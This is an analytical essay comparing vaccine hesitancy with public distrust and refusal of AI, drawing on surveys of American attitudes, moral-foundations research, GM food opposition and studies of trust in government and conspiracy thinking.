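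About 16% of the parents were highly hesitant and 73% had low hesitancy. Parents who cared strongly about purity had 2.15 times the odds of high rather than low hesitancy compared with other parents, after adjustment for age, education and the other five moral foundations. The odds ratio was 2.19 for liberty and 0.43 for authority, so parents who respected authority were less likely to be highly hesitant. Concern about harm and fairness made no measurable difference, although Amin and colleagues point out that traditional vaccine messages often appeal to those two foundations.

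*Association of Moral Values with Vaccine Hesitancy*, the Communication Initiative's summary of the research, describes a second survey of 464 parents that connected these values to particular beliefs. Parents who cared about purity and liberty were more likely to think that vaccines contain poisons, and those who cared about liberty were more likely to think that compulsory vaccination violates civil liberties. Some of this explanation is close to restating the finding, because a parent who thinks the government interferes too much will naturally think so about vaccination too. Hornsey and colleagues used the same statement about government interference to measure worldview, so the two theories partly describe the same result.

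Later research links vaccine hesitancy to a concern for liberty more consistently than to a concern for purity. Wolsko and Marino (2025), in *Integrating sociocultural theories to inform public health response*, surveyed 1,025 unvaccinated American adults in two rounds during the winter of 2020–21. Individualism, which is close to the concern for liberty, predicted a lower intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine in both rounds, while purity did so only in the second. They also note that earlier studies had linked respect for authority with more hesitancy in one case and less in another.

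If concerns about purity cause hesitancy, a message that addresses those concerns should change hesitant parents' minds. In a randomised experiment in Argentina, *Moral foundations messaging to improve vaccine attitudes*, a purity-themed post raised parents' trust in vaccines by 0.33 points on a 10-point scale. It had no detectable effect on parents whose children had missed vaccines, though the sample included few such parents. *Using moral foundations in government communication to reduce vaccine hesitancy*, a study of official Dutch leaflets from 2011 to 2019, found that uptake was higher when the leaflets used more language about authority and liberty, but the link with purity was weak. The authority result does not fit the theory well, since highly hesitant American parents tended to care less about authority than parents with few doubts did.

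Purity could plausibly matter for AI. Many people might feel that there is something wrong with having a chatbot write a letter of condolence, even if the letter comforts the widow who receives it. It would count against the theory if people's purity scores did not help predict who refuses AI after accounting for how much harm they expect from it. Such feelings probably also depend on what the AI is used for. Eriksson (2025), in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?*, surveyed 587 Americans using a list of 100 AI applications and argues that moral judgements about the applications are systematic enough to predict.

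Concern for liberty could lead people to oppose both government use of AI and government regulation of it. A man who thinks the government interferes too much may refuse to let a government AI system assess his benefit claim, and he may dislike an AI regulator just as much for the same reason. Some people who distrust AI may therefore not welcome an oversight body's help.

### Ignorance or distrust

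In *Vaccine Hesitancy in the Industrialized North*, the philosopher Maya Goldenberg attributes vaccine hesitancy to a crisis of trust in scientific and medical institutions. She rejects what researchers call the information deficit view, which holds that people reject a technology because they don't know or understand the facts, so the remedy is to explain them. Many vaccine campaigns, and presumably many "AI literacy" courses, are based on this view. Goldenberg thinks talk of a "war on science" has led health experts to see doubtful parents as ignorant, irrational or hostile to expertise.

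Part of Goldenberg's evidence comes from parents, who often report that doctors silenced or disrespected them when they raised a concern. Some then turned to less conventional sources. She also cites a national American survey in which 40% of Black parents and 32% of Hispanic parents gave their worry about vaccines the highest possible rating, compared with 15% of white parents. Black parents were also more likely than white parents to distrust their child's healthcare provider. Goldenberg adds that people often argue about the evidence when their disagreement is about values. Studies of side effects can't settle a question such as how far a government may overrule a family.

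The same survey, though, found more worry among parents with less education. In Amin and colleagues' first survey, parents with a graduate degree scored about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale of hesitancy than parents who had not gone beyond high school, even after adjustment for their moral values. Betsch and colleagues found that people who know more about vaccines tend to be more confident in them. The near-zero result for education across 24 countries is evidence against a link, but years of schooling are only a rough guide to what people know about vaccines. Ignorance probably plays some part in hesitancy. Goldenberg has better grounds for denying that it is the main cause, or that explaining the facts is enough to overcome hesitancy.

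Her own account would fail if, among people with equal knowledge, those who trusted health institutions were just as hesitant as those who didn't. It would also be weakened if distrust followed from doubts about vaccines instead of causing them. Researchers have to be careful with the measurements, since many scales of vaccine confidence include trust in the authorities, which guarantees a correlation between the two. The remedy she favours, rebuilding trust, faces the same problem as leaflets, because Brewer and colleagues found that interventions that change what people think have hardly increased vaccination. Rebuilding trust is also harder than handing out facts.

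The information deficit view is hard to apply to AI because some of the people who know most about the technology distrust the companies that make it. McClain and colleagues found that most of the university experts they surveyed had little or no confidence in American companies to handle AI responsibly, and a literacy course would not change that. But many of these experts presumably use AI every day, so distrust doesn't always lead to refusal.

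Distrust may explain refusal of AI better than refusal of vaccines in one respect. A doctor who recommends a measles vaccine usually doesn't work for the manufacturer, while much of what the public hears about a chatbot's safety comes from the company selling it. A University of Queensland research project, *Understanding the factors that influence consumer trust in AI-driven healthcare technologies*, uses vaccine hesitancy as a case study because its researchers expect similar problems of trust when AI enters healthcare, though they have not yet tested this hypothesis.

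But distrust can't explain every refusal. An illustrator might believe everything an AI company says about its image generator, including that it is fast, cheap and nearly as good as she is, and refuse to use it because she thinks such a product will harm her profession. The more she trusts the company's claims, the stronger her objection becomes.

### Is hesitancy a defect?

Calling someone hesitant suggests that they are on the way to saying yes and need some help to get there. Critics object that the word treats reasonable dissent as a defect to be cured. The Social Science Research Council's *Lessons from past failure* similarly objects that the label "anti-vaxxer" groups believers in a vast government plot with parents who have ordinary questions. It calls some nervousness about a brand-new COVID-19 vaccine "quite logical". It also shows how hard it is to find a neutral term. One group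 of sceptics asked journalists to call them "vaccine risk aware", which implies that doctors are unaware of the risks.

Researchers sometimes build the judgement into their categories. Holford and colleagues' 11 roots include "unwarranted beliefs" and "distorted risk perception". Researchers can defend those names for a long-established vaccine because they know roughly how large the risks are, but for AI they often couldn't say whose perception was distorted. More than half the experts in McClain and colleagues' survey were very worried about biased decisions by AI. A psychologist who classified that worry as a distorted perception of risk in a member of the public would have to classify it the same way in those experts.

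A good reply is that explaining an attitude leaves open whether it is justified. If a man distrusts face recognition because the police once arrested his brother by mistake, the arrest explains his distrust, but only tests of the software can show how often it misidentifies people. The same is true of enthusiasm. An investor may have faith in AI largely because of the shares he owns and still be right about the technology.

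I think the reply works for a plain finding such as "people who value liberty are more likely to refuse", but less well for theories of motivated reasoning. Hornsey and colleagues asked why people would *want* to reject the evidence on vaccines, which makes sense only if the evidence is already clear. Asking the same about people who refuse AI assumes that the evidence favours AI. It would be fairer to ask everyone, including enthusiasts, what would change their mind. If somebody answers "nothing", that weakens their claim to have followed the evidence, although their position may never have rested on evidence. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) addresses this problem in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, which accepts that moral opposition to AI could be reasonable and examines whether the facts about AI and the psychology of moralising support that.

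### Vegans and genetically modified food

In Georgia Tech's *‘AI Veganism’*, David Joyner, who teaches computing there, compares refusing AI to being vegan, a lasting choice rather than a stage people pass through. Vegans, he points out, don't generally start eating meat once they get used to the idea. Their usual reasons are ethics, the environment and health, and he finds a parallel to each. Some people avoid AI because companies trained it on writers' and artists' work without their informed consent. Others worry about the electricity and water it uses. In a survey at Cambridge University, some students avoided AI because they thought it might make them lazy. Students are often among the first to take up a new technology, so fear of novelty seems an unlikely explanation for their refusal.

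Veganism is a good model for people who decline to use AI on principle. The comparison doesn't require assuming that they are ignorant or wrong, and it suggests that they may remain a small but lasting minority. (Joyner reports that estimates of the vegan share of the US population go up to 4%.) It also suggests asking them whether they would use a model whose makers had paid for all the training material and ran it on clean power. Anyone who says yes objects to how companies make and run AI now, which companies could change.

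The comparison with veganism covers only some refusal of AI, though. Many people who don't use chatbots have no moral objection to them and just aren't interested. A vegan can also order something else, whereas a job applicant may not know that a program has sorted her application, let alone have a way to avoid it.

Opposition to genetically modified (GM) food is a better parallel for the views of people who want to stop AI for everyone. *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) found that 64% of Americans in its survey opposed GM food. Of these opponents, 71% agreed that it should be prohibited no matter what the risks and benefits. Psychologists call this consequence insensitivity and take it as a sign of moral conviction. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reported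 a later survey of 1,599 people, which found consequence insensitivity among 81% of opponents in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France.

In *No Absolutism Here* (2016), Gray and Schein doubted that the supposed absolutists really meant what they said. They reanalysed the first survey and found that even these people's moral judgements depended mostly on how harmful they thought GM food was. Perceived harm accounted for 30 times as much of the variation as disgust did. They argued that the survey had recorded only an "empty absolutism" in answer to a hypothetical question. The original researchers rejected the criticism in *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*.

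Gray and Schein have a point. Someone convinced that GM food is poisonous may be unable to imagine it as safe, and ticking "no matter what" has no consequences for them. But in the 2025 survey, the opponents who gave that answer were more committed than the others. They were less willing to eat GM food and more willing to campaign against it. They may still be open to persuasion. In a conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) reported that opposition responds specifically to arguments that address the moral objection.

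GM food and vaccines share a weakness as analogies for AI, because the evidence that they are safe is stronger. Scott and colleagues cite independent reviews that found no meaningful environmental risks from GM farming beyond those of conventional farming. Life scientists are also far more positive about GM food than the public, according to the abstract of a research review in Neuroscience News' *Confronting ‘Yucky’ Attitudes About Genetically Engineered Foods*. Opposition to GM food therefore shows that people can keep opposing a technology despite good evidence of its safety, but it doesn't show that opponents of AI are ignoring such evidence, because for much of AI there isn't yet enough. The benefits of AI are also easier for users to notice. A shopper can barely tell that her cornflakes contain modified maize, while a chatbot can save her an hour's work, which may reduce opposition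 in a way that GM food never could.

None of the analogies covers every kind of AI refusal. Vaccines remain the best comparison when a doctor offers a patient a particular AI tool. Veganism fits better when a student refuses to use chatbots, and opposition to GM food fits better when residents fight a data centre.

### Three predictions

Some people who refuse AI will keep refusing it after seeing good evidence that it is safe. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* offers early support for this prediction. Most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said that proof of its benefits would not change their view. People may be poor judges of what would persuade them, so a better test would give them real evidence and a real choice. For example, a clinic could show independent test results to patients who had declined an AI note-taker, then offer it again. The tests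 would have to address each patient's worry, because evidence of accuracy would not reassure someone worried about privacy. If nearly all the patients then accepted, the prediction would be wrong.

Distrust of institutions should predict refusal better than lack of knowledge does. To test this, researchers need to measure both equally well in the same people. An unreliable quiz about AI would make knowledge look unimportant even if it mattered a great deal. Researchers should also compare the answers with records of who opted out, since people who dislike AI may say they distrust AI companies just to express that dislike. If knowledge predicted refusal better, the information deficit view, which holds that people refuse because they lack information, should be reconsidered.

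People who refuse vaccines should be more likely than others to refuse AI, because conspiracy thinking and reactance are not specific to medicine, but the overlap should be small. Hornsey and colleagues' figures imply that their four roots together account for about 15% of the variation in vaccine attitudes. If the same roots affected attitudes to AI in exactly the same way, and nothing else connected the two attitudes, the correlation between them would be about 0.15. If both attitudes also follow a bell curve, someone in the most anti-vaccine tenth of the population would have roughly a 15% chance of being in the most anti-AI tenth, compared with 10% for people in general.

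Even that is probably too high, since disgust at needles has no clear counterpart in AI. A much larger overlap would suggest that something else, such as politics, connects vaccine refusal and AI refusal. If conspiracy thinking is the main link, the overlap should also be larger in countries such as Australia and Germany, where such thinking is closely tied to vaccine attitudes, than in most of Asia, where the tie is weaker.

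## Surveys of who distrusts AI and why

The Pew Research Center has asked U.S. adults every year since 2021 whether they are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of adults were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. Concern is broader than distrust, since someone can worry about jobs and still believe what a chatbot tells her.

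### Concern levelled off, except among the young

In 2021, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was 38% in 2022 and jumped to 52% in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. It has stayed within two points of 52% since then, though the shares within individual age groups have changed much more.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 55% |
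| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 59% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 51% | 52% |

Since 2024, concern has risen by 16 points among adults under 30 and fallen by nine among those aged 50 to 64, so the national figure has barely changed. Each age group includes different people from year to year, because people leave the youngest group when they turn 30 and teenagers join it when they become adults.

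Other polls are more consistent about young adults than about the overall trend. Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University found that American attitudes to AI improved for two years and then became less favorable in 2026, especially among young adults (Gallup, 2026). Pew's series shows almost no improvement in those years. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, October 2026) reports a poll conducted with the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% of adults called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Among people under 30, 65% called it bad, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

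Unfamiliarity with AI does not seem to explain concern about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. The two groups are about equally concerned about AI. Among adults under 30, who have most of their working lives ahead of them, 73% now expect AI to leave the country with fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024.

The evidence on jobs isn't entirely consistent, though. CBS News (2026) found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. A month later, Pew found them just as likely to expect this as people aged 30 to 64, and more likely than people over 65.

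All of these polls are American, and international surveys have tended to find Americans among the more worried, so 52% is a poor estimate of the worldwide figure.

### More use, but no more enthusiasm

Americans' use of chatbots has grown quickly, but their concern about AI has barely changed. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that about a quarter use one every day. Concern was at 51% in 2024 and 52% in 2026. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which counts anyone who tried one once, while in 2026 it asked whether they ever use one. The new wording should produce a lower figure, so the rise in use is probably real.

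Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that AI use is growing while views of it are worsening. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of the poll's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier.

Part of the explanation may be that people judge AI more harshly for society than for themselves. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected it to harm society over the next 20 years and 16% expected it to help. For their own lives, the figures were 31% and 23%. The October poll showed the same gap: 50% called AI good for them personally, while most called it bad for society. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 2,519 adults, 49% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, and 35% saw it as that risky for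 the average American.

A hesitant parent typically fears a vaccine's side effects in their own child, while much of the benefit of vaccination goes to other people. AI roughly reverses this pattern, since the user often gets the benefit and the feared harm falls on the public. If so, a person's distrust of AI may affect how she votes more than whether she uses a chatbot, and counting users will leave out much of that distrust.

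Some of the growth in use may also involve little choice. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots at work, and some of them presumably have a manager who expects it. Search engines place AI summaries above the results whether or not users ask for them, and 60% of adults say they read these. Pew's figures don't separate willing users from resigned ones, just as vaccination rates don't separate people who wanted the vaccine from those who merely went along with it.

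### Is distrust of AI more common than vaccine hesitancy?

No survey measures attitudes to vaccines and to AI in the same way. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked 2,480 American adults in May 2026 about four false claims: that scientists have proved that the MMR vaccine causes autism, that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus, that mRNA vaccines can alter a person's DNA, and that measles vaccines are more dangerous than measles. Only 8% thought all four were probably or definitely true, while 55% thought all four were probably or definitely false. Another 31% gave a mixture of answers and were unsure about at least half of the claims.

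Even if everyone in the mixed group counted as hesitant, which would overstate hesitancy, the total would be 39%, below the 52% who are more concerned than excited about AI. But KFF measured belief in particular falsehoods, and a parent can reject all of them and still delay vaccinating a child. KFF's respondents might look more doubtful if asked whether vaccines made them feel concerned or excited.

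The contrast in behaviour is much larger. About 20% of adults don't use chatbots and say they are not at all likely to start within a year (40% of the 51% who don't use them), while only 2% to 3% of American parents refuse childhood vaccines. But doctors recommend vaccines to nearly every family and schools commonly require them, whereas most people can ignore chatbots without anybody noticing, so the 20% is more comparable to the share of people who don't want a smartwatch than to a rate of refusal.

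Many people are in the middle on both vaccines and AI. For each vaccine claim, at least half of adults said only that it was "probably" true or "probably" false, and 37% were equally concerned and excited about AI. Vocal opponents of either technology therefore poorly represent the typical doubter.

### Why non-users stay away

The first prediction from the 5C model was that people who avoid AI would give a range of reasons, not only distrust. Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users about five possible reasons. The last column of the table gives the closest of the five Cs for each reason.

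| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Major or minor reason | Nearest C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% | Complacency, in the neutral sense of low perceived need |
| Worried about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 79% | Confidence |
| Don't trust chatbots to be accurate | 45% | 76% | Confidence |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% | Constraints |
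| Think others will judge them | 3% | 14% | None |

The prediction does only moderately well. The reasons cover three of the five Cs, and more than half of non-users say that not knowing how to use a chatbot plays some part, which a campaign to build trust would not fix. But at least 79% cite some kind of distrust, since that many mention privacy, though they usually give other reasons too.

The reasons overlap too much to sort people into types. Because 83% mention lack of interest and 79% mention privacy, at least 62% must mention both. Some of these people may have lost interest because of privacy concerns. Others may never have wanted a chatbot and ticked the privacy box because it sounded sensible.

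Fear of being judged falls under the social influences that Brewer and WHO include in their accounts of vaccination, but it doesn't fit the 5C model, which leaves out what friends and neighbours think. Very few non-users report this fear, but surveys may undercount it because people tend to underestimate how much others influence them and the fear is slightly embarrassing to admit.

Two of the Cs have no row in the table because Pew didn't ask whether people had studied the risks and benefits or stayed away for the sake of others. It also didn't list as reasons the beliefs that AI companies have exploited artists or that using a chatbot is wrong. An illustrator who refuses on principle would have had to tick "not interested", so the 83% may include some of the most determined refusers as well as the most indifferent people.

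### How many object on moral grounds

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues first analyzed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Moral language about AI was about as common as moral language about vaccines and GM food, and it surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. This shows that AI had become a moral subject in the news, but it is weaker evidence about the public's views, because editors write headlines and favor conflict.

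The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, companionship and legal work. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed the uses outright. Most opponents gave answers that psychologists associate with moral conviction. They would object even if the AI proved beneficial (consequence insensitivity), they objected to small amounts of use as well as large, and they thought it was wrong regardless of local customs.

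If most opponents of a use of AI are moral opponents, they make up at least 3% of the public when 6% oppose that use, and at least 22% when 44% do. Moral opponents may therefore be a tiny group for one use and a sizeable minority for another. An early version of the research found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI art, AI companionship and legal AI, but apparently not for chatbots, the fourth use it examined and the kind of AI that people most often have a chance to use or refuse.

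People who objected to one use of AI tended to object to the others. A single underlying score for moral opposition explained the answers better than separate scores for each use. The researchers take this as a sign of a general moral feeling about AI, which people have first and justify later. Opponents usually defended their position in practical terms, which the researchers see as further support. But those practical reasons could be sincere, or people may give a stranger the argument most likely to persuade and keep a deeper conviction to themselves.

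*Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI and found that acceptability varied greatly and predictably from use to use. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) accounted for 91.4% of the variation between uses. This is compatible with the idea of one general feeling about AI, because that idea concerns differences between people, not between uses. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that people who dislike AI art more than their neighbours do also tend to dislike AI lawyers more. Nearly everyone might still prefer a program that spots faulty brakes to one that writes love letters. In the survey of uses, unnaturalness made its own contribution to the predictions, which is some support for the idea that concerns about purity matter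 for AI.

The moralisation study's most useful evidence is behavioural. The researchers invited earlier participants back 75 and 573 days later for a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42% less.

This partly answers Gray and Schein's objection about GM food, that people who say "no matter what" are making an empty declaration. These participants gave up a real advantage, some of them more than a year and a half after the survey. But the result doesn't show that *moral* conviction was the reason. Someone who merely finds chatbots irritating might score fairly high on moralisation and also avoid them in the task. To separate moral conviction from dislike, researchers would need to compare people who dislike AI equally but differ in whether they think it is wrong.

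What people say and what they do therefore both give decent support to the prediction that some refusers will keep refusing despite good evidence. These refusers are a minority, though, and nobody has yet tried to persuade them with independent proof that a particular system is safe.

### Do the same people refuse both?

If people who reject vaccines were sceptical of science in general, they would probably be open to arguments against AI too. *Science skepticism across 24 countries* (Rutjens, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such general scepticism exists by asking 5,973 people about climate change, vaccines, GM food and evolution. Each number in the table is the change in scepticism, on a seven-point scale, associated with a one-point rise in the predictor when the other predictors stay the same. A dash means there was no statistically clear link.

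| Predictor | Climate change | Vaccines | GM food | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith in science | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Science literacy (0–8) | – | −0.11 | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| Political conservatism (1–10) | 0.14 | 0.05 | – | 0.06 |
| Spirituality | – | 0.07 | – | – |
| Religious orthodoxy | – | – | – | 0.36 |
| Concern for purity | – | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Belief that companies corrupt science | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 | – |

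Low faith in science went with scepticism about climate change, evolution, vaccines and GM food, but the other factors varied by subject. Conservatism mattered most for climate change and religious orthodoxy for evolution, while spirituality had a clear link only with vaccine scepticism. People who thought companies corrupt science were warier of GM food but less sceptical about climate change, presumably because they suspected oil companies of spreading doubt about it.

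Scepticism also varied by topic within countries. France had the highest average scepticism about GM food, at 5.7 out of 7, but scored only 2.1 on vaccines. Doubt about one scientific claim is evidently a poor predictor of doubt about another.

About two-thirds of the study's participants were men, and scepticism about each subject was measured with a single statement. For vaccines it was "Vaccinations cause autism", which a parent might reject while still refusing vaccines in the name of liberty. The study also didn't cover AI, so it only gives a reason to expect that distrust of AI has its own mixture of causes. Even low faith in science, the factor common to the subjects studied, may not apply to AI, since a physics teacher with great faith in science may distrust chatbots because they make things up.

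American party politics currently makes it less likely that the same people will distrust both vaccines and AI. In KFF's poll, 44% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats were in the mixed group on vaccine claims. Democrats are more negative about AI, with 63% calling it bad for society in October 2026, compared with 47% of Republicans. Fox News (2026) likewise found in April that 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably, while 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably.

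This pattern may not last. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) found the reverse in five survey experiments. Those experiments asked about AI for consequential tasks such as diagnosing disease, so the difference may reflect the question as well as the passage of time. Still, an oversight body could learn little about the psychology of refusal from an overlap that depends on which party currently likes AI.

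Age, by contrast, links the two attitudes, because younger adults are more likely both to be unsure about vaccine claims and to call AI bad for society. Whether a survey finds an overlap could therefore depend on which ages and parties its sample overrepresents.

KFF also comes closest to directly comparing AI use and vaccine beliefs in the same people, and the result goes against the prediction. Among adults who ask AI for health advice at least weekly, 35% thought it probably or definitely true that the MMR vaccine has been proved to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never ask. Frequent users were also more likely to believe the claim about mRNA and DNA. The link remained after KFF controlled for factors such as age, race, education and party.

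The poll can't establish that chatbots are spreading vaccine myths. People who already doubt their doctor may turn to a chatbot for another opinion. KFF found that adults without a health professional they trusted were much more likely to believe the myths. In another report from the same month, KFF (2026) noted that people on lower incomes more often turn to social media or AI because of the cost of care or trouble getting it. Frequent users of AI may also spend more time on social media, which was more strongly linked to belief in vaccine myths. To find out how chatbots affect beliefs, researchers would have to assign people at random to use one or not.

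For predicting who refuses AI, though, the direction of the correlation matters more than the direction of cause. Vaccine doubters are more common among people who ask AI about their health every week, the opposite of what we would expect if they generally avoided AI. They may distrust doctors and official advice in particular, and see chatbots as a way to avoid both. Someone with that attitude might refuse an AI note-taker at the clinic but ask ChatGPT about the prescription at home.

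### Conspiracy beliefs about AI

General conspiracy thinking is the most likely psychological link between refusing vaccines and refusing AI. In *Dark Future*, Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025) gave 788 people in Turkey a questionnaire they had built on conspiracy beliefs about AI. Scores correlated at 0.51 with a general measure of conspiracy thinking. Hornsey and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between general conspiracy thinking and hostility to vaccines. If general conspiracy thinking were the only link between AI conspiracy beliefs and hostility to vaccines, the two would correlate at about 0.51 × 0.33, or 0.17. That is a weak correlation, close to the earlier estimate of 0.15 for vaccine and AI attitudes.

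Even this may be too high, because much of the questionnaire isn't about conspiracies. One of the draft statements was "AI systems will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans". Many AI researchers consider at least the first half likely, and the statement doesn't involve a conspiracy. Other parts cover job losses, the arms race and damage to relationships. The average score was well above the midpoint, and scores correlated more strongly with anxiety about AI taking jobs (0.65) than with general conspiracy thinking, so the scale may largely measure worry.

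In October 2026, a third of Americans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. They may be wrong, but it would be a mistake to label them conspiracy theorists in a survey, because they are making a prediction, not accusing anyone of a secret plan. A better questionnaire would ask about secret plans, such as whether AI companies are hiding one from the public, separately from predictions about the technology.

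The sample was also young, with an average age of 25, and the researchers recruited it through social media and internet forums. They measured what people believed about AI but not whether they used it, so these Turkish students might hold very negative views of AI and still use it for their coursework.

### Does knowing more about AI make people accept it?

The vaccine research suggests that knowledge helps a little. In the 24-country study, each extra correct answer on an eight-question science test went with a drop of 0.11 points in scepticism about vaccines. For GM food the drop was 0.20, or 1.6 points on the seven-point scale between a score of zero and a perfect score. Rutjens and colleagues conclude that lack of knowledge was the main driver of scepticism only for GM food. That slightly understates their result for vaccines, where science literacy predicted scepticism at least as clearly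 as spirituality did.

The experts in McClain and colleagues' survey were much more optimistic about AI than the public. Their knowledge may explain the difference, but their optimism may also have come before their expertise, since people who dislike AI are unlikely to make a career of it. A career in AI also gives people reasons to think well of it.

Young adults are a counterexample to the idea that familiarity with AI reduces distrust. CBS News notes that they more often report using AI and understanding it well, yet their opinion of it has worsened the most. In the Turkish study, graduates scored slightly higher on AI conspiracy beliefs than people with only a high school education (3.75 against 3.51 out of 5), though a degree does not necessarily indicate knowledge of AI.

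One problem is that researchers measure knowledge of AI in different ways. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), a study of how people reason about whether a use of AI is acceptable, measured AI literacy by asking participants how far they agreed with a set of statements. These ratings partly measure confidence. A test with right answers, like the one Rutjens and colleagues used for science, would be better evidence, though researchers would have to rewrite it every few months.

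What a person knows about AI also matters. A nurse who has learned that chatbots sometimes invent references will trust them less for references, but may use them more for everything else. An artist who learns how companies collect training data could turn against AI permanently. There is no reason to expect these different kinds of knowledge to have the same effect, so the prediction that distrust matters more than ignorance remains untested for AI.

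### What the wording of a question can hide

Some poll results suggest that Americans hate AI and others that they are evenly divided about it, and results can differ even within one survey. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 46% had a negative view of AI, but 57% thought its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. The table compares these results with some others.

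| Poll | What people judged | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% |
| NBC News, in The Washington Times, February–March 2026 | General view of AI | 46% | 26% |
| The same NBC News poll | Costs against benefits | 57% | 34% |
| McClain and Park, June 2026 | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% |
| ABC News, October 2026 | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% |

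The positive answers vary even more than the negative ones, from 9% to 42%. Much of this is probably because the polls offered different answer options. In February, Pew let people say that AI would be equally good and bad for society, or that they weren't sure, and 44% chose one of those options. In the October poll, nearly everyone chose a side. If opinion hadn't changed in between, the people in the middle must have split 26 to 17 in AI's favour when they had to choose. That is a big assumption, since the polls were eight months apart and only Pew asked about the next 20 years. But the split suggests that many people in the middle are mildly positive, and that a question without a middle option makes the public look more divided than it is.

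Questions about use have similar problems. Pew found that 49% of adults use chatbots, while YouGov (2026) found that 65% had used "AI tools", a broader category that includes tools people tried only once. Only 22% said they used them regularly. People also can't report use they haven't noticed. One in ten adults told Pew they weren't sure whether they ever read AI summaries in search results. Vaccination is easier to report because people notice an injection and parents can check the record.

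Moral objections are particularly hard to measure with a single question. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, measured principled opposition by asking people whether they agreed, for example, that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable. Someone might agree because she believes machines should never decide who dies, or because she expects them to shoot the wrong people. The paper acknowledges that testing the second kind of opposition would require questions that vary the weapons' expected performance or the harm to civilians. A survey about AI in clinics could do the same by asking one group about an AI note-taker that makes more mistakes than a doctor and another group about one that makes fewer.

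Attitudes to AI are usually harder to compare over time than attitudes to vaccines, because the technology changes more between surveys. A parent who worried about the MMR vaccine in 2021 and again in 2026 was judging much the same product. A survey respondent in 2021 might have taken "AI" to mean a smart speaker or a film recommendation, but in 2026 might take it to mean a program that does their job. Pew's national figure has hardly changed since 2023, but the same answer may now express a different opinion.

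## Surveys of trust in the governments and companies behind AI

Goldenberg blames vaccine hesitancy on distrust of institutions. If she is right and AI is similar, people who distrust AI companies, or the governments that regulate them, should refuse AI more often than others. Surveys show a modest link between trust in government and vaccination. Surveys about AI mostly link distrust to people's opinions of AI rather than to refusal, and many people who distrust AI companies use their products anyway.

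### Trust in government and COVID-19 vaccination

*Conspiracism and government distrust predict COVID-19 vaccine refusal* (Zilinsky and Theocharis, 2025) uses survey answers from 19,037 people in the United States, Brazil and 17 European countries. The survey took place in April and May 2022, when people in Europe and the United States had already had several chances to get vaccinated. 14.1% of participants said they would not get vaccinated.

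Participants rated how far they agreed that "Most of the time I can trust the government to do what is right." After adjustment for age, education, political views, news habits and conspiracy thinking, the expected refusal rate was 5.1% among the most trusting people and 14.3% among the least trusting. The paper reports this as an 11-point difference, though the figures are 9.2 points apart. At least one of them may be too low, because 14.1% of the whole sample refused, which is very unlikely if the rate was only 14.3% among the least trusting. Either way, the gap is roughly ten points.

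Conspiracy thinking made a bigger difference (16 points). But one of the four statements used to measure it was that, even in a democracy, "a few people will always run things anyway", and plenty of people who merely distrust politicians would agree with that. Adjusting for conspiracy thinking therefore also removes some ordinary distrust, so the ten-point gap may understate how much distrust matters.

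Trust in government is a poor guide to what any one person will do. If we picked one refuser and one other person at random and guessed that the less trusting one was the refuser, we would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Using everything the researchers measured raises this to 78%. When they set their model to catch 78% of refusers, it also wrongly flagged 36% of everyone else. Because refusers are a small minority, about three in four of the people it flagged would not have been refusers.

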